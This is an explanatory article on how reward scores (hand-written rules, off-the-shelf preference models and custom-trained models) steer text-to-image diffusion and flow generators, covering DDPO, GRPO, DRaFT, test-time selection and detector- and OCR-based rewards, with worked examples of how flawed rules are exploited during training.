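# Reward signals for steering image generation models: hand-written, off-the-shelf and custom-trained

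## How a reward score steers an image generator

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written request, called the prompt, into a picture. Engineers train it on a very large collection of captioned images, and it learns to produce similar pictures. Users tend to want more specific qualities, such as four cats when they ask for four, legible lettering on a shop sign, or a picture they prefer to the alternatives. Captions seldom record these qualities, so a generator trained only to imitate the collection produces them unreliably. Since about 2023, developers have therefore added a second stage of training, in which they score finished pictures and use an algorithm to adjust the generator towards pictures that score well. The score is called the reward, and the generator before this stage is called the base model. Chatbot developers had already used this method with human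 ratings of text.

### From noise to a picture

Most of the generators in this research are diffusion models or flow models. Both make an image by removing noise in small steps. In training, engineers take a real image $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$ in a proportion $t$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the picture is clean and at $t=1$ only noise is left. The network receives the mixture $x_t$, the proportion $t$ and the prompt $c$, and has to predict the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$, which is the direction in which this picture dissolves into noise. Generation runs the other way. The sampler starts from pure noise, gets a velocity from the network, takes a small step against it, and repeats:

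$$x_{i-1} = x_i - (\sigma_i - \sigma_{i-1})\,v_\theta(x_i, \sigma_i, c)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $\sigma_i$ is the noise level at step $i$, which falls from 1 to 0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), an open model used in much of the recent research, takes 40 steps by default.

*Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes diffusion and flow models as two formulations of one process. They differ in the schedule by which image and noise mix, and their usual samplers differ in a way that matters for steering. The usual diffusion sampler adds a little fresh noise at every step, so one starting point can lead to many pictures. A flow sampler normally adds none, so the starting noise and the prompt together determine the picture.

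### The objective, and where the score comes from

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the goal of steering as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c),\; x_0 \sim p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)}\big[\,r(x_0, c)\,\big]$$

For each prompt drawn from a list, the model generates a picture, and $r$ scores the picture together with the prompt. The goal is to make the average score as high as possible. The formula doesn't specify how $r$ computes the score, which in practice has three main sources.

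A hand-written reward is an explicit rule that computes a score from the image itself or from the output of an object detector or text reader. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores images for counting prompts with $1 - |N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}| / N_{\text{ref}}$, where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of objects requested and $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number detected. If the prompt asks for four cats and the detector finds three, the image scores 0.75.

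An off-the-shelf preference model is a published network, trained on people's ratings or comparisons of images, that the experimenter uses unchanged. PickScore, a common choice, was trained on a large set of human choices between two images for the same prompt. Its single score combines how well an image matches the prompt with its visual quality.

A custom-trained reward model learns from labels gathered for one experiment, task or product. For example, a furniture retailer could have its staff mark a few thousand generated rooms as usable or unusable and train a small network to predict the marks. Grading by a general vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, falls between the hand-written and off-the-shelf approaches, because a person writes the question and an existing network grades the image.

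Each of these scores only approximates what people want, and the difference matters once an algorithm optimizes for it. Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises while the quality it should measure stays flat or falls. Liu and colleagues also count a loss of variety among the images as reward hacking. A rising reward curve looks the same with or without hacking, so they also scored their images on four quality measures that were not used in training.

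### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Making a good picture more likely requires an algorithm to use the picture's current likelihood. Nobody can compute this exactly for a diffusion model, because the model makes each picture through dozens of network calls and countless paths lead to the same picture. One early workaround, reward-weighted regression, generates pictures and retrains the network on them with its ordinary loss, giving high-scoring pictures more weight. That loss only bounds the likelihood, so the method optimizes the objective very approximately.

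Black and colleagues got round the problem by looking at the steps instead of the picture. Their algorithm, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), treats each denoising step as a decision. The situation at step $t$ consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image; the decision is the slightly cleaner image that comes next. The reward is zero until the last step, when the finished picture gets its score. Each step draws from a bell curve whose centre the network predicts and whose width the sampler fixes, so the probability of a single step is exact and cheap to compute. The gradient of the objective is then

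$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right]$$

The first factor is the direction to move the weights to make the step just taken more probable. The second scales that move by the final score. When these moves are averaged over many pictures, steps that tend to lead to high scores become more probable and the others less probable. This method is called a policy gradient, and it is the standard tool of reinforcement learning.

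The formula uses only the reward's value, so there is no need to calculate how the reward would change if a pixel changed. DDPO can therefore use any score, even the size of the image file.

In each round of the published runs, the generator made 256 pictures in 50 steps each, and the reward function scored them. The program subtracted the prompt's running average from each score and divided by the running standard deviation, so that each picture was judged against the usual results for its prompt. It then updated the weights, discarded the pictures and started the next round with the updated model. A second version makes four updates from each batch. It multiplies each term by the ratio of the step's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio to a narrow range around 1 so that pictures from the older model cannot cause large changes. Both versions beat reward-weighted regression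 on all three rewards in the comparison, two based on file size and one on aesthetic ratings. *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a 2026 survey, credits DDPO as the first systematic treatment of diffusion as sequential decision-making and compares this approach to training language models with human feedback.

### The group-relative update

DDPO judges a picture against a running average. The group-relative update (GRPO), which came from language models, judges it against its siblings. The generator makes $G$ pictures for one prompt, and each picture's advantage is

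$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The update makes pictures that score above their group's average more probable and those that score below it less probable. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) explains that this comparison removes the need to train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward to expect from each situation. Like DDPO, the update uses the reward only as a number, so it accepts any score.

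Take four pictures with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5, and the four squared deviations average 0.05, which makes the standard deviation about 0.224. The best picture's advantage is 0.3 / 0.224, or about 1.34. Now take four pictures that the reward can hardly tell apart:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.224 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
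| 0.800, 0.801, 0.802, 0.803 | 0.8015 | 0.00112 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

The division erases the difference between a large score gap and a negligible one. Some programs add a tiny constant to the denominator, but this softens the effect only slightly. The effect may do little harm when the reward comes from a reliable rule. But when it comes from a preference model, a gap of 0.001 is probably noise or a quirk of the model, and training reinforces it as strongly as a real improvement. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an illusory advantage and trace reward hacking to it, since preference models often give similar pictures tightly clustered scores. In experiments on language models, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) likewise found that the division mattered little when rewards were sparse and free of noise, but hurt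 when they were dense and noisy.

*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) examines the simplest fix, which is to leave the division out. The top advantages in the example then become 0.3 and 0.0015, a ratio of 200 to 1. Pref-GRPO keeps the division and replaces the scores with win rates from pairwise comparisons. Four pictures ranked without ties have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which normalise to the same four advantages as before, so any improvement has to come from a judge that orders similar pictures more reliably than a single score does.

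A group of pictures that all get the same score provides no information for steering the model. This problem is worst for difficult prompts with all-or-nothing rewards. If the base model succeeds once in a hundred tries, a group of 24 pictures contains no successes about 79% of the time.

Flow models had to be adapted because a policy gradient requires randomness in each step, and a flow sampler has none after the starting noise. Liu and colleagues rewrote the sampler to add fresh noise at every step, with a correction that preserves the overall distribution of images at each noise level. They also found that they could train on rough images made in 10 steps and still use the full 40 steps to generate images for users, which considerably reduced the computation needed to collect samples. On GenEval, a test that uses an object detector to check counts, colours and positions, their training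 raised SD3.5-M's score from 63% to 95%.

The method spread quickly. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) counted more than 200 papers by March 2026. Developers now use the method on models they release. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes one such model, trained with both an aesthetic reward and a reward for matching the prompt. The survey also lists weaknesses of the basic method, including that it gives every denoising step the same final score, although the early steps settle the layout and the late ones only refine detail. A later variant, DenseGRPO, estimates the finished picture after each step, scores the estimate, and credits the step with the change in score.

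### The KL penalty

If the reward is all that counts, nothing holds the generator to pictures that look like pictures. Most recipes therefore charge it for moving away from the base model:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0, c)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when they coincide. The constant $\beta$ sets the price. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) gives the ideal solution of this trade-off, often called the reward-tilted distribution:

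$$p^*(x_0) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{base}}(x_0)\, e^{\,r(x_0)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the base model is equally likely to produce two pictures, with rewards of 0.8 and 0.2. At $\beta = 1$ the ideal steered model prefers the first by a factor of $e^{0.6}$, about 1.8. At $\beta = 0.2$ the factor is $e^3$, about 20. A picture that the base model would never produce keeps a probability of zero at any price.

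For a flow model, the penalty has a simple form. The steered and base models use the same amount of noise at each step, so the divergence between them at that step equals the squared distance between their predicted velocities, times a known factor. To compute it, the developer has to run the base model alongside the one in training. The penalty depends only on distance, so it penalizes a useful departure from the base model as much as a harmful one of the same size. Black and colleagues used no penalty and instead picked, by eye, the last saved version before the pictures began to deteriorate.

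### Following the reward's own slope

A policy gradient method estimates how to raise the score by generating images and scoring them. Many rewards are differentiable, which means the program can directly compute how the score would change with each pixel. A preference model is differentiable because it is a neural network, but a detector's object count is not, because it jumps from three to four instead of changing gradually.

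*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), which uses the slope of the reward score. DRaFT generates a picture, scores it, and then applies the chain rule backwards from the score to the pixels, then through the denoising steps from last to first, and at each step to the weights. This is backpropagation, the usual procedure for training neural networks, run through the whole sampler.

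A long chain uses too much memory, because every step's intermediate results have to stay available. The gradient can also grow enormously over 50 steps, because it is multiplied by a matrix of derivatives at each one. Clark and colleagues reduced memory use by training a small set of add-on weights (LoRA) and recomputing intermediate results on demand. To limit the gradient's growth, they sent it back through only the last $K$ steps. The best trade-off between reward and computing time came at $K = 1$. They found that this still changed the whole sampling process, and so could alter a picture's composition, because the same add-on weights act at every step. A variant, DRaFT-LV, adds fresh noise to the finished picture a few times and sums the gradients over the copies, which made training about twice as efficient for about 10% more computation. An earlier method, ReFL, stops at a random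 late step and scores the network's one-step prediction of the finished picture.

In 2023, DRaFT raised scores on an aesthetic predictor more than 200 times faster than DDPO, although its pictures eventually collapsed into near-copies of one another. Memory use and long gradient chains are still problems on larger models. The 2026 framework by Wang, Niu and colleagues generates the picture without tracking gradients, stores the path, and recomputes only a few chosen steps. Its memory use therefore depends on how many steps it chooses, and the gradient passes through at most one derivative matrix between steps.

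A reward that isn't differentiable can sometimes be rewritten so that it is. Clark and colleagues wrote a differentiable version of JPEG compression, and to remove people from a market scene, they used a detector's confidence scores and box areas instead of a count. In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) put gradient-based and score-only methods into one mathematical form and found that they have opposite weaknesses. Gradient-based estimates vary little from sample to sample, but many are badly biased at the early, noisy steps, where they rely on a blurry guess at the final image. Score-only estimates are unbiased but grow noisier towards the end. They reallocated effort across the steps to account for this, and their score-only version reached 0.97 on GenEval with about a fifth of the estimated training compute of an earlier method.

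### Steering at generation time

A reward can also steer an image while it is being generated, without changing the model's weights. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) lists the main options. Guidance adds the reward's gradient to each denoising step to push the image towards a higher score. Noise optimisation uses the gradient to adjust the starting noise, and has to start again for each prompt. Best-of-$N$ selection generates $N$ images and keeps the one with the highest reward. Resampling methods generate several images in parallel, drop the low-scoring ones partway through and continue from copies of the high-scoring ones.

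| Route | What it changes | Reward it needs | Extra cost per picture afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO, group-relative update | Weights | Any score | None |
| DRaFT, ReFL | Weights | Differentiable | None |
| Guidance | Each denoising step | Differentiable | Reward gradients during sampling |
| Noise optimisation by gradient | Starting noise | Differentiable | Repeated generation |
| Best-of-$N$, resampling | Which candidates survive | Any score | Several candidates |

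Most reward models are trained only on clean images, but the sampler's intermediate states during guidance are mostly noise. Universal guidance, a 2023 method, therefore scores the network's current guess at the clean picture. The same year, Black and colleagues compared it with DDPO on a single prompt, "wolf", using the LAION aesthetics predictor, which was trained on 176,000 human ratings on a scale of 1 to 10. Averaged over 50 pictures, the base model scored 5.95, the guided model 6.14, and the model trained with DDPO 6.63. A guided picture took almost two minutes on one graphics processor, compared with four seconds for an ordinary one. This is weak evidence for a general ranking because it covers one word and one old base model, with guidance settings meant for style transfer. The predictor was also both the target and the measure, so the figures show how far each method raised the score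 but not whether the wolves looked better.

Selecting among samples is a stronger alternative to training. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, measured how much of Flow-GRPO's gain on GenEval a user could get by sampling the base model several times and keeping the picture that the training reward scored highest. For single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colours, choosing among 4 to 10 pictures from the base model matched one picture from the trained model. For spatial relations, such as a cup to the left of an umbrella, the base model got 16% of pictures right and the trained model 94%, and even choosing among 128 base samples per prompt did not close the gap. With 32 samples per prompt, the base model produced a correct picture for only 69% of the prompts, because its successes cluster on some prompts and hardly occur on others. If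 every prompt had a 16% chance of success per sample, 32 samples would almost always include a correct picture. Choosing among eight samples recovered 90% of the gain on GenEval's other five skills and 41% on spatial relations.

On harder prompts the balance can tip the other way. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, took models trained on GenEval to GenEval2, a more demanding successor. With one picture per prompt, the official Flow-GRPO model scored 0.235 and the base model 0.180. With the best of 32 they were level, and with the best of 128 the base model led by 0.685 to 0.666. Their formula for the trained model's lead at $N$ samples accounts for the reversal:

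$$A_N = \int_0^1 \Delta Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

Here $\Delta Q(u)$ is the trained model's lead at quantile $u$ of the reward distribution. For example, $u = 0.5$ compares the two models' median pictures. All quantiles count equally at $N = 1$, but by $N = 128$ the top 1% get about 72% of the weight. Training had improved the typical picture, but the model produced fewer of the rare excellent ones. With preference rewards, however, the trained models kept most of their lead at every $N$.

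Both studies selected images with the same reward they used to score the results, which makes selection look better than it is if the reward is flawed. In *Flash-BoN* (2026), selecting with ImageReward, another off-the-shelf preference model, raised the ImageReward score from 0.33 to about 1.22 within the first batch of candidates, but the score barely rose over the rest of the 300-second budget. The selected images drifted towards one narrow style whatever the prompt. Resampling uses its candidates more efficiently, and the method in *Test-Time Scaling of Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models with Noise-Rejuvenated Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) achieved higher ImageReward scores than plain selection with two, four and eight candidates. Its images followed the prompt more consistently but became somewhat less varied as the strength of the reward increased.

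## Hand-written rewards: file size, object counts and legible text

A programmer can write a working reward in a few lines of code, without collecting ratings first. Anyone can read the formula behind the score. The simplest of these rewards measure only the image file.

### Scoring the file

Black and colleagues used file size in their first experiments. People almost never caption a picture with its size in kilobytes, so a generator trained on captions can't respond to a request for a small file. The researchers fixed every picture at 512 by 512 pixels, so its file size depended only on how far JPEG could compress it. JPEG uses few bytes for smooth areas and many more for fine, irregular detail. One run rewarded small files and another large ones. Both started from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open model, and drew their prompts from a list of 398 animals in the ImageNet photograph collection.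 Generating, scoring and training on 50,000 pictures took about four hours on a pod of Google's TPU chips.

The run for small files removed the backgrounds and smoothed away detail on the animals. The run for large files added sharp edges and high-frequency noise. As that training continued, the animals disappeared and only noise remained.

A computer can measure file size exactly, so these outcomes come from the rule itself, which has no term for the animal in either version. A blank square makes about the smallest file at this resolution and random noise about the largest, so training that fully optimized for either rule would produce no animals. The rule for large files also has no practical level at which a picture is good enough, while a rule about content can have one. If the prompt asks for four cats, a picture with four cats gets full marks, and adding a fifth doesn't raise the score.

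### Counting objects

A rule about what an image contains needs a program that can detect it. Much of the research takes its rule from *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), which began as a test for comparing generators. *GenEval* fills in short templates such as "a photo of [number] [object]s" with 80 everyday object names, 11 basic colours, the numbers two to four, and four directions (above, below, left and right). The 553 resulting prompts test six skills: drawing one object, two objects, a given number of objects, an object in a given colour, two objects in a given arrangement, and two objects that each have their own colour (attribute binding).

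The program first runs an object detector, Mask2Former, on the picture. For each object it finds, the detector returns a name, a box, an outline and a confidence between 0 and 1. The program discards objects with a confidence below 0.3, or below 0.9 for counting prompts, because the detector tends to report extra, low-confidence boxes when a picture contains several objects of one kind. To check an arrangement, the program compares the centres of the two boxes and requires a minimum distance between them, proportional to the size of the boxes. To check a colour, it cuts out the object, paints the surroundings grey and uses CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to pick the closest description from a list such as "a photo of a red bench" and "a photo of a blue bench". The picture passes only if every check succeeds.

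Ghosh and colleagues compared these verdicts with 6,000 human annotations of 1,200 images. The detector-based program agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time. A CLIP similarity score agreed with the annotators 80% of the time overall, but it was 22 percentage points behind the program on counting, because a single similarity number is a poor measure of how many objects a picture contains.

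Liu and colleagues gave partial credit when they turned the test into a reward, because a pass-or-fail rule provides no training signal when every picture in a group fails. Their counting formula, $1 - |N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}| / N_{\text{ref}}$, penalizes extra and missing objects equally. If the prompt asks for four objects, drawing either five or three scores $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. An error of one object lowers the score more when the prompt asks for fewer objects, so drawing three instead of two scores 0.5. The formula has no lower limit, and drawing five instead of two scores −0.5.

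For colours and arrangements, a picture with the right number of objects earns part of the reward, and the correct colour or arrangement earns the rest. Zhang and Liu examined the released code to see how large each part is. The code averages a list of credits, one for each requirement in the prompt. When two objects are present but in the wrong arrangement, it records full credit for each count, and then both a 0 and a 1 for the arrangement. The average is 3/4. They also measured how often pictures for the 100 arrangement prompts landed at each level, before and after the training that Liu and colleagues did with this reward:

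| Reward | What the picture contains | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both objects once, arranged as requested | 15.7% | 94.3% |
| 0.75 | Both objects once, arranged differently | 24.3% | 1.6% |
| 1/3 | One object missing or doubled | 38.3% | 3.6% |
| 0 or less | Two or more counting errors | 21.7% | 0.5% |

Partial credit lets training continue when no picture is right, but it can also reinforce a wrong one. If four pictures for "a cup left of an umbrella" score 0.75, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, the mean is 0.354 and the standard deviation is 0.266, so the first picture gets an advantage of about 1.49. Training then makes that picture more likely, even though the cup is on the wrong side. This still helps at first, because the generator has to draw both objects before it can place them. It can learn the placement only from groups with at least one correct arrangement.

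### Reading text

Rules for lettering follow the same pattern, with a text reader in place of the detector. The reader, usually called an OCR system (for optical character recognition), turns the picture into a string of characters. The program then calculates the edit distance $N_e$ between that string and the requested text, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Liu and colleagues used

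$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\; 0\right)$$

where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is now the number of characters requested. If the prompt asks for a sign that says "BOOKSTORE" and the reader returns "BOOKSTURE", one of nine letters is wrong and the score is $1 - 1/9$, or about 0.89. The lower limit of 0 stops a long string of gibberish from receiving a negative score.

Companies have used rewards of this kind in large models. *TextRefine* (2026) lists Seedream 2.0 and 3.0, which render text in Chinese and English, along with X-Omni and BLIP3o-NEXT. The rewards for all of these models score the recognized string of characters and ignore the shapes of the letters.

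### What training on the two rules achieved

The 2025 Flow-GRPO experiments by Liu and colleagues are the standard demonstration that rules like these work. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on each task, using 24 Nvidia A800 GPUs, groups of 24 pictures per prompt, and a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.04$. For the GenEval task, they generated new prompts from the official templates and removed any that matched a test prompt, even if the two objects were in a different order. They also used more prompts of the kinds the base model handled poorly. Of every 17 training prompts, seven concerned arrangement, five counting and three attribute binding, and none was for a single object. For the text task, GPT-4o wrote 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts of the form "A sign that says", followed by the words to write.

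Training raised the model's GenEval score from 63% to 95%, above the 84% scored by GPT-4o, one of the strongest image generators at the time. Counting improved from 50% to 95% and arrangement from 24% to 99%. In 2023, the best open model that Ghosh and colleagues tested had arranged objects correctly in only 15% of its pictures. Attribute binding improved the least among the difficult skills, reaching 86%. The score on the text task rose from 59% to 92%.

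Neither reward contains a term for image quality. To find out whether quality had suffered, Liu and colleagues generated pictures for DrawBench, a varied set of prompts unrelated to the training tasks, and scored them with several models. DeQA detects distortion and damaged texture, and the other four predict human ratings or preferences:

| Measure on DrawBench | Base model | Trained on GenEval | Trained on text |
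|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | 5.39 | 5.25 | 5.32 |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 4.01 | 4.06 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 22.37 | 22.44 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 3.51 | 3.42 |

The aesthetic and distortion scores fell slightly and the three preference scores rose. The KL penalty did much to preserve image quality, since a GenEval run without it reached the same 95% but produced clearly worse images. The table shows that the model kept its general ability, but not how good its pictures of four giraffes look, because the table's scores come from different prompts. The table also doesn't measure variety. Zhang and Liu later found that the GenEval-trained model's pictures for the same prompt were about a third less varied than the base model's.

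The 92% for text is an average of partial scores, because Liu and colleagues used the reward itself as their measure of accuracy. Zhang and Liu tested the released model on 200 prompts and also counted the pictures with a perfect score. The average reward rose from 0.54 to 0.92, while the share of perfect pictures rose from 19% to 64%. The share of perfect pictures matters more to a shop that wants to print the sign, and more than a third of the signs still contained a mistake.

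### When the detector or reader is wrong

Training treats the detector's output as correct, so its mistakes become part of the reward. Ghosh and colleagues described three common mistakes. When objects of the same kind overlap, the detector may merge their boxes and count too few. It is less reliable on clip art and other simple drawings, which look unlike the photographs it was trained on. When an object has holes, the outline can include the background showing through them, which interferes with the colour check. A reward with these weaknesses probably favours objects that stand apart, even when the prompt would suit a crowded scene.

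The detector's mistakes matter more as the generator improves, because they make up a larger share of the pictures it rejects. Suppose it rejects every wrong picture but also 3% of the correct ones. If 60% of a generator's pictures are correct, the detector rejects about 42 in every 100, and fewer than two of those are mistakes. If 99% are correct, the same detector rejects about four in every 100, and about three of those are mistakes.

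*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that GenEval agreed well with human judgment when it came out but has since drifted away from it, with errors of up to 17.7 percentage points for current models. *EPIC* (2026), which describes a method for controlling pictures during generation, used GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 of its own pictures that GenEval's program had rejected. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them (83.7%) correct. This isn't the program's overall error rate, because the check covered only rejected pictures, and the second opinion came from another model. Still, it suggests that a developer whose generator already scores above 90% should look at the remaining failures before training on them.

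Text readers can overlook malformed letters when grading, because their developers train them to recover the intended words from imperfect images, such as a partly hidden street sign. If the generator draws an "E" with a missing stroke, the reader may return a normal "E", so the picture gets full marks. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TextPecker*, also found that readers often skip badly blurred text altogether.

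Zhu and colleagues asked systems to report how many characters in a generated picture were malformed. On English pictures, three specialist text readers scored 0 on the F1 measure, which combines the share of reported faults that are real with the share of real faults reported, and runs from 0 to 1. General vision-language models did little better, with GPT-5 scoring 0.17 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.11. Zhu and colleagues then trained their own reader, which scored 0.86, on 1.4 million samples. About half were annotated by hand and the rest were synthetic, many with strokes deleted, swapped or added.

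With this reader they could add a term for the shape of the letters:

$$S_Q = \text{clip}\left(1 - 5\,\frac{N_a}{N_P},\; 0,\; 1\right)$$

Here $N_P$ is the number of characters in the picture, $N_a$ is the number that are malformed, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. The factor of 5 means that even a few malformed characters noticeably lower the score. Two out of 40 lower it to 0.75, and it reaches 0 when a fifth of the characters are malformed. The full reward averages $S_Q$ with a score for how well the words match.

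The results suggest that the ordinary text reward is flawed but still very useful. Zhu and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, another open generator, and scored its English lettering with their own reader:

| Reward used to train FLUX.1-dev | Letter shape | Match with the requested words |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.672 | 0.336 |
| Ordinary text reader, whole-string comparison | 0.976 | 0.602 |
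| Ordinary text reader, word-by-word comparison | 0.976 | 0.644 |
| New reader, word-by-word comparison | 0.984 | 0.702 |
| New reader, with the letter-shape term added | 0.988 | 0.719 |

The ordinary reward brought most of the improvement in letter shape, even though its reader rarely detects malformed letters. This is probably because badly drawn letters often do cause reading errors, so the reward penalizes the worst of them. In the later rows, changing how the program compares the words improved the match without affecting letter shape, and changing the reader improved both. The last two rows have an advantage, however, because the same reader supplied the reward and the measurement. On another test, training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the new reward instead of the ordinary one raised the word accuracy reported by a standard reader from 0.51 to 0.60, while the new reader's own match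 score fell from 0.67 to 0.59. Zhu and colleagues think the disagreement shows that ordinary readers overrate malformed text. Ratings by people would be needed to determine which reader is right.

### When the rule is wrong

A perfect detector would still leave the programmer to decide what counts as correct. GenEval's official rule accepts a picture if it contains *at least* the requested number of each object, except on counting prompts, where the program also rejects extra objects. The training reward reaches its maximum only when each object appears *exactly* the requested number of times. Zhang and Liu applied both rules to the same pictures:

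| Skill | Base, official | Base, strict | Trained, official | Trained, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Colours | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Arrangement | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Attribute binding | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| All prompts | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

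The difference comes entirely from pictures with extra objects, which make up 13% of the base model's output and less than 3% of the trained model's. The generator learned in training to leave out a second bench when the prompt says "a bench", but this does not raise its official score. The strict rule suits users who want exactly one of something, but many people would accept a photo of a bench with another bench behind it, and the official rule suits them better. Switching between the two rules changes the base model's score on two-object prompts by 28 points.

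The prompt "a purple bear" shows how a rule can fail even when the detector is right. The base model draws a purple toy, presumably because most purple bears in its training pictures are toys. The detector labels the toy "teddy bear", which is a separate category from "bear", and the rule accepts only "bear". All 128 of the base model's pictures failed this way, as did all 32 from the model that Liu and colleagues trained. When Zhang and Liu checked the pictures against "teddy bear" instead, all of them passed. A person would probably have accepted the toy. A version trained without the KL penalty learned to draw the animal in all 32 of its pictures. It satisfied the rule by no longer drawing toys, even though a toy is a reasonable reading of the prompt.

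Other prompts have similar wording problems. For "a black kite and a green bear", the models draw the kite as a bird of prey, which is a correct use of the word but doesn't match the detector's category. Ghosh and colleagues anticipated some of these cases and changed "mouse" to "computer mouse", but left "kite" unchanged. For "a book above a laptop", the base model draws a book lying on a laptop, often hiding it. Most of these pictures fail because the rule requires both objects to be detected, with the book higher up in the picture. The templates also add an "s" to every noun, which produced the prompt "four benchs".

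Text rules are just as sensitive to small choices. The released Flow-GRPO code ignores capitalization and spaces, and it gives full marks whenever the requested text appears anywhere in what the reader returns. Suppose the prompt asks for a sign that says "OPEN" and the generator writes the word twice. The published formula gives a score of $1 - 4/4 = 0$ because the reader's string has four surplus letters. The released code gives the same sign a 1, and it also gives full marks to a sign that says "REOPENED". *VAR RL Done Right* (2026) divides the edit distance by the length of the longer string, which would give the doubled sign 0.5 if the program compares the full strings. Its reward also uses the reader's confidence in each word and subtracts a penalty for surplus or missing text. All these versions agree on a perfect sign and a blank one, but they score the images in between differently,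 which affects what the model learns from a group-relative update because that update compares scores within a group of images.

### Costs and limits

The main advantage of a rule is that people can inspect it. When a picture fails, GenEval's program reports which object is missing or which count is wrong, which let researchers trace the purple bear failure to a category name and correct the score. A preference model returns a single number that doesn't identify what went wrong.

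Rules also take fairly little compute to run. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a test of prompts that include negated statements, uses a detector-based check with 1.24 billion parameters that takes 0.78 seconds per image and 6.3 GiB of memory. Vision-language models that agreed with people about as well had 8 to 38 billion parameters, used 16.8 to 73.0 GiB and took 0.49 to 3.29 seconds. The detector's clearest advantage is in memory, since the fastest of these models was quicker. The models also need more compute for each additional question about a picture, whereas the detector runs once. The released Flow-GRPO configuration scores 1,152 pictures in each round. One processor handling them one at a time would need about 15 minutes with the detector and 63 minutes with the slowest model.

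Scoring is only part of the computation, because the generator also has to make the pictures and learn from them. Zhang and Liu trained a generator with the GenEval reward for 27 hours on a single 24 GB graphics processor. Using 14,000 pictures, they raised the strict score from 0.51 to 0.56 on prompts absent from training.

Detector-based rewards also work on noisy images. The images that Flow-GRPO scores during training still contain visible noise, and Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, developed a sampler that removes it. The cleaner images sped up training with both preference models and detector-based rewards, but final scores rose with preference models and stayed similar with detectors. This makes sense because a detector can still count the objects in a grainy image, while a model trained to judge beauty may give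 that image a lower score.

A hand-written rule needs no new labels, but its detector depends on labels that others collected earlier, and these limit what the rule can check. GenEval's detector recognizes 80 kinds of object, and its templates combine them in a few fixed ways. With 80 objects and three numbers, only 240 counting prompts are possible. The test uses 80 of them, which left Liu and colleagues 160 for training. A developer who needs the generator to draw five violins has to find a detector that recognizes violins or train one on new labels, as Zhu and colleagues did for malformed letters.

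Hand-written rewards can't measure some qualities, even with a perfect detector. A programmer can write a rule that checks for four giraffes, but nobody has a formula for whether a giraffe looks real or whether people will enjoy a composition. GenEval gives the same score to a striking photograph of four giraffes and to four stiff cut-outs on a grey background, provided the detector recognizes them. Ghosh and colleagues asked their annotators how realistic the objects looked, but the GenEval score doesn't include realism. A programmer could add measurable stand-ins such as sharpness or contrast, but the file-size experiments show what can happen when training pushes one simple measurement to an extreme. For video, Liu and colleagues suggest that detectors and object trackers could encourage some physical realism and consistency between frames, but they expect the field to need more advanced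 reward models as well.

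## Off-the-shelf preference models: how they are built and what they miss

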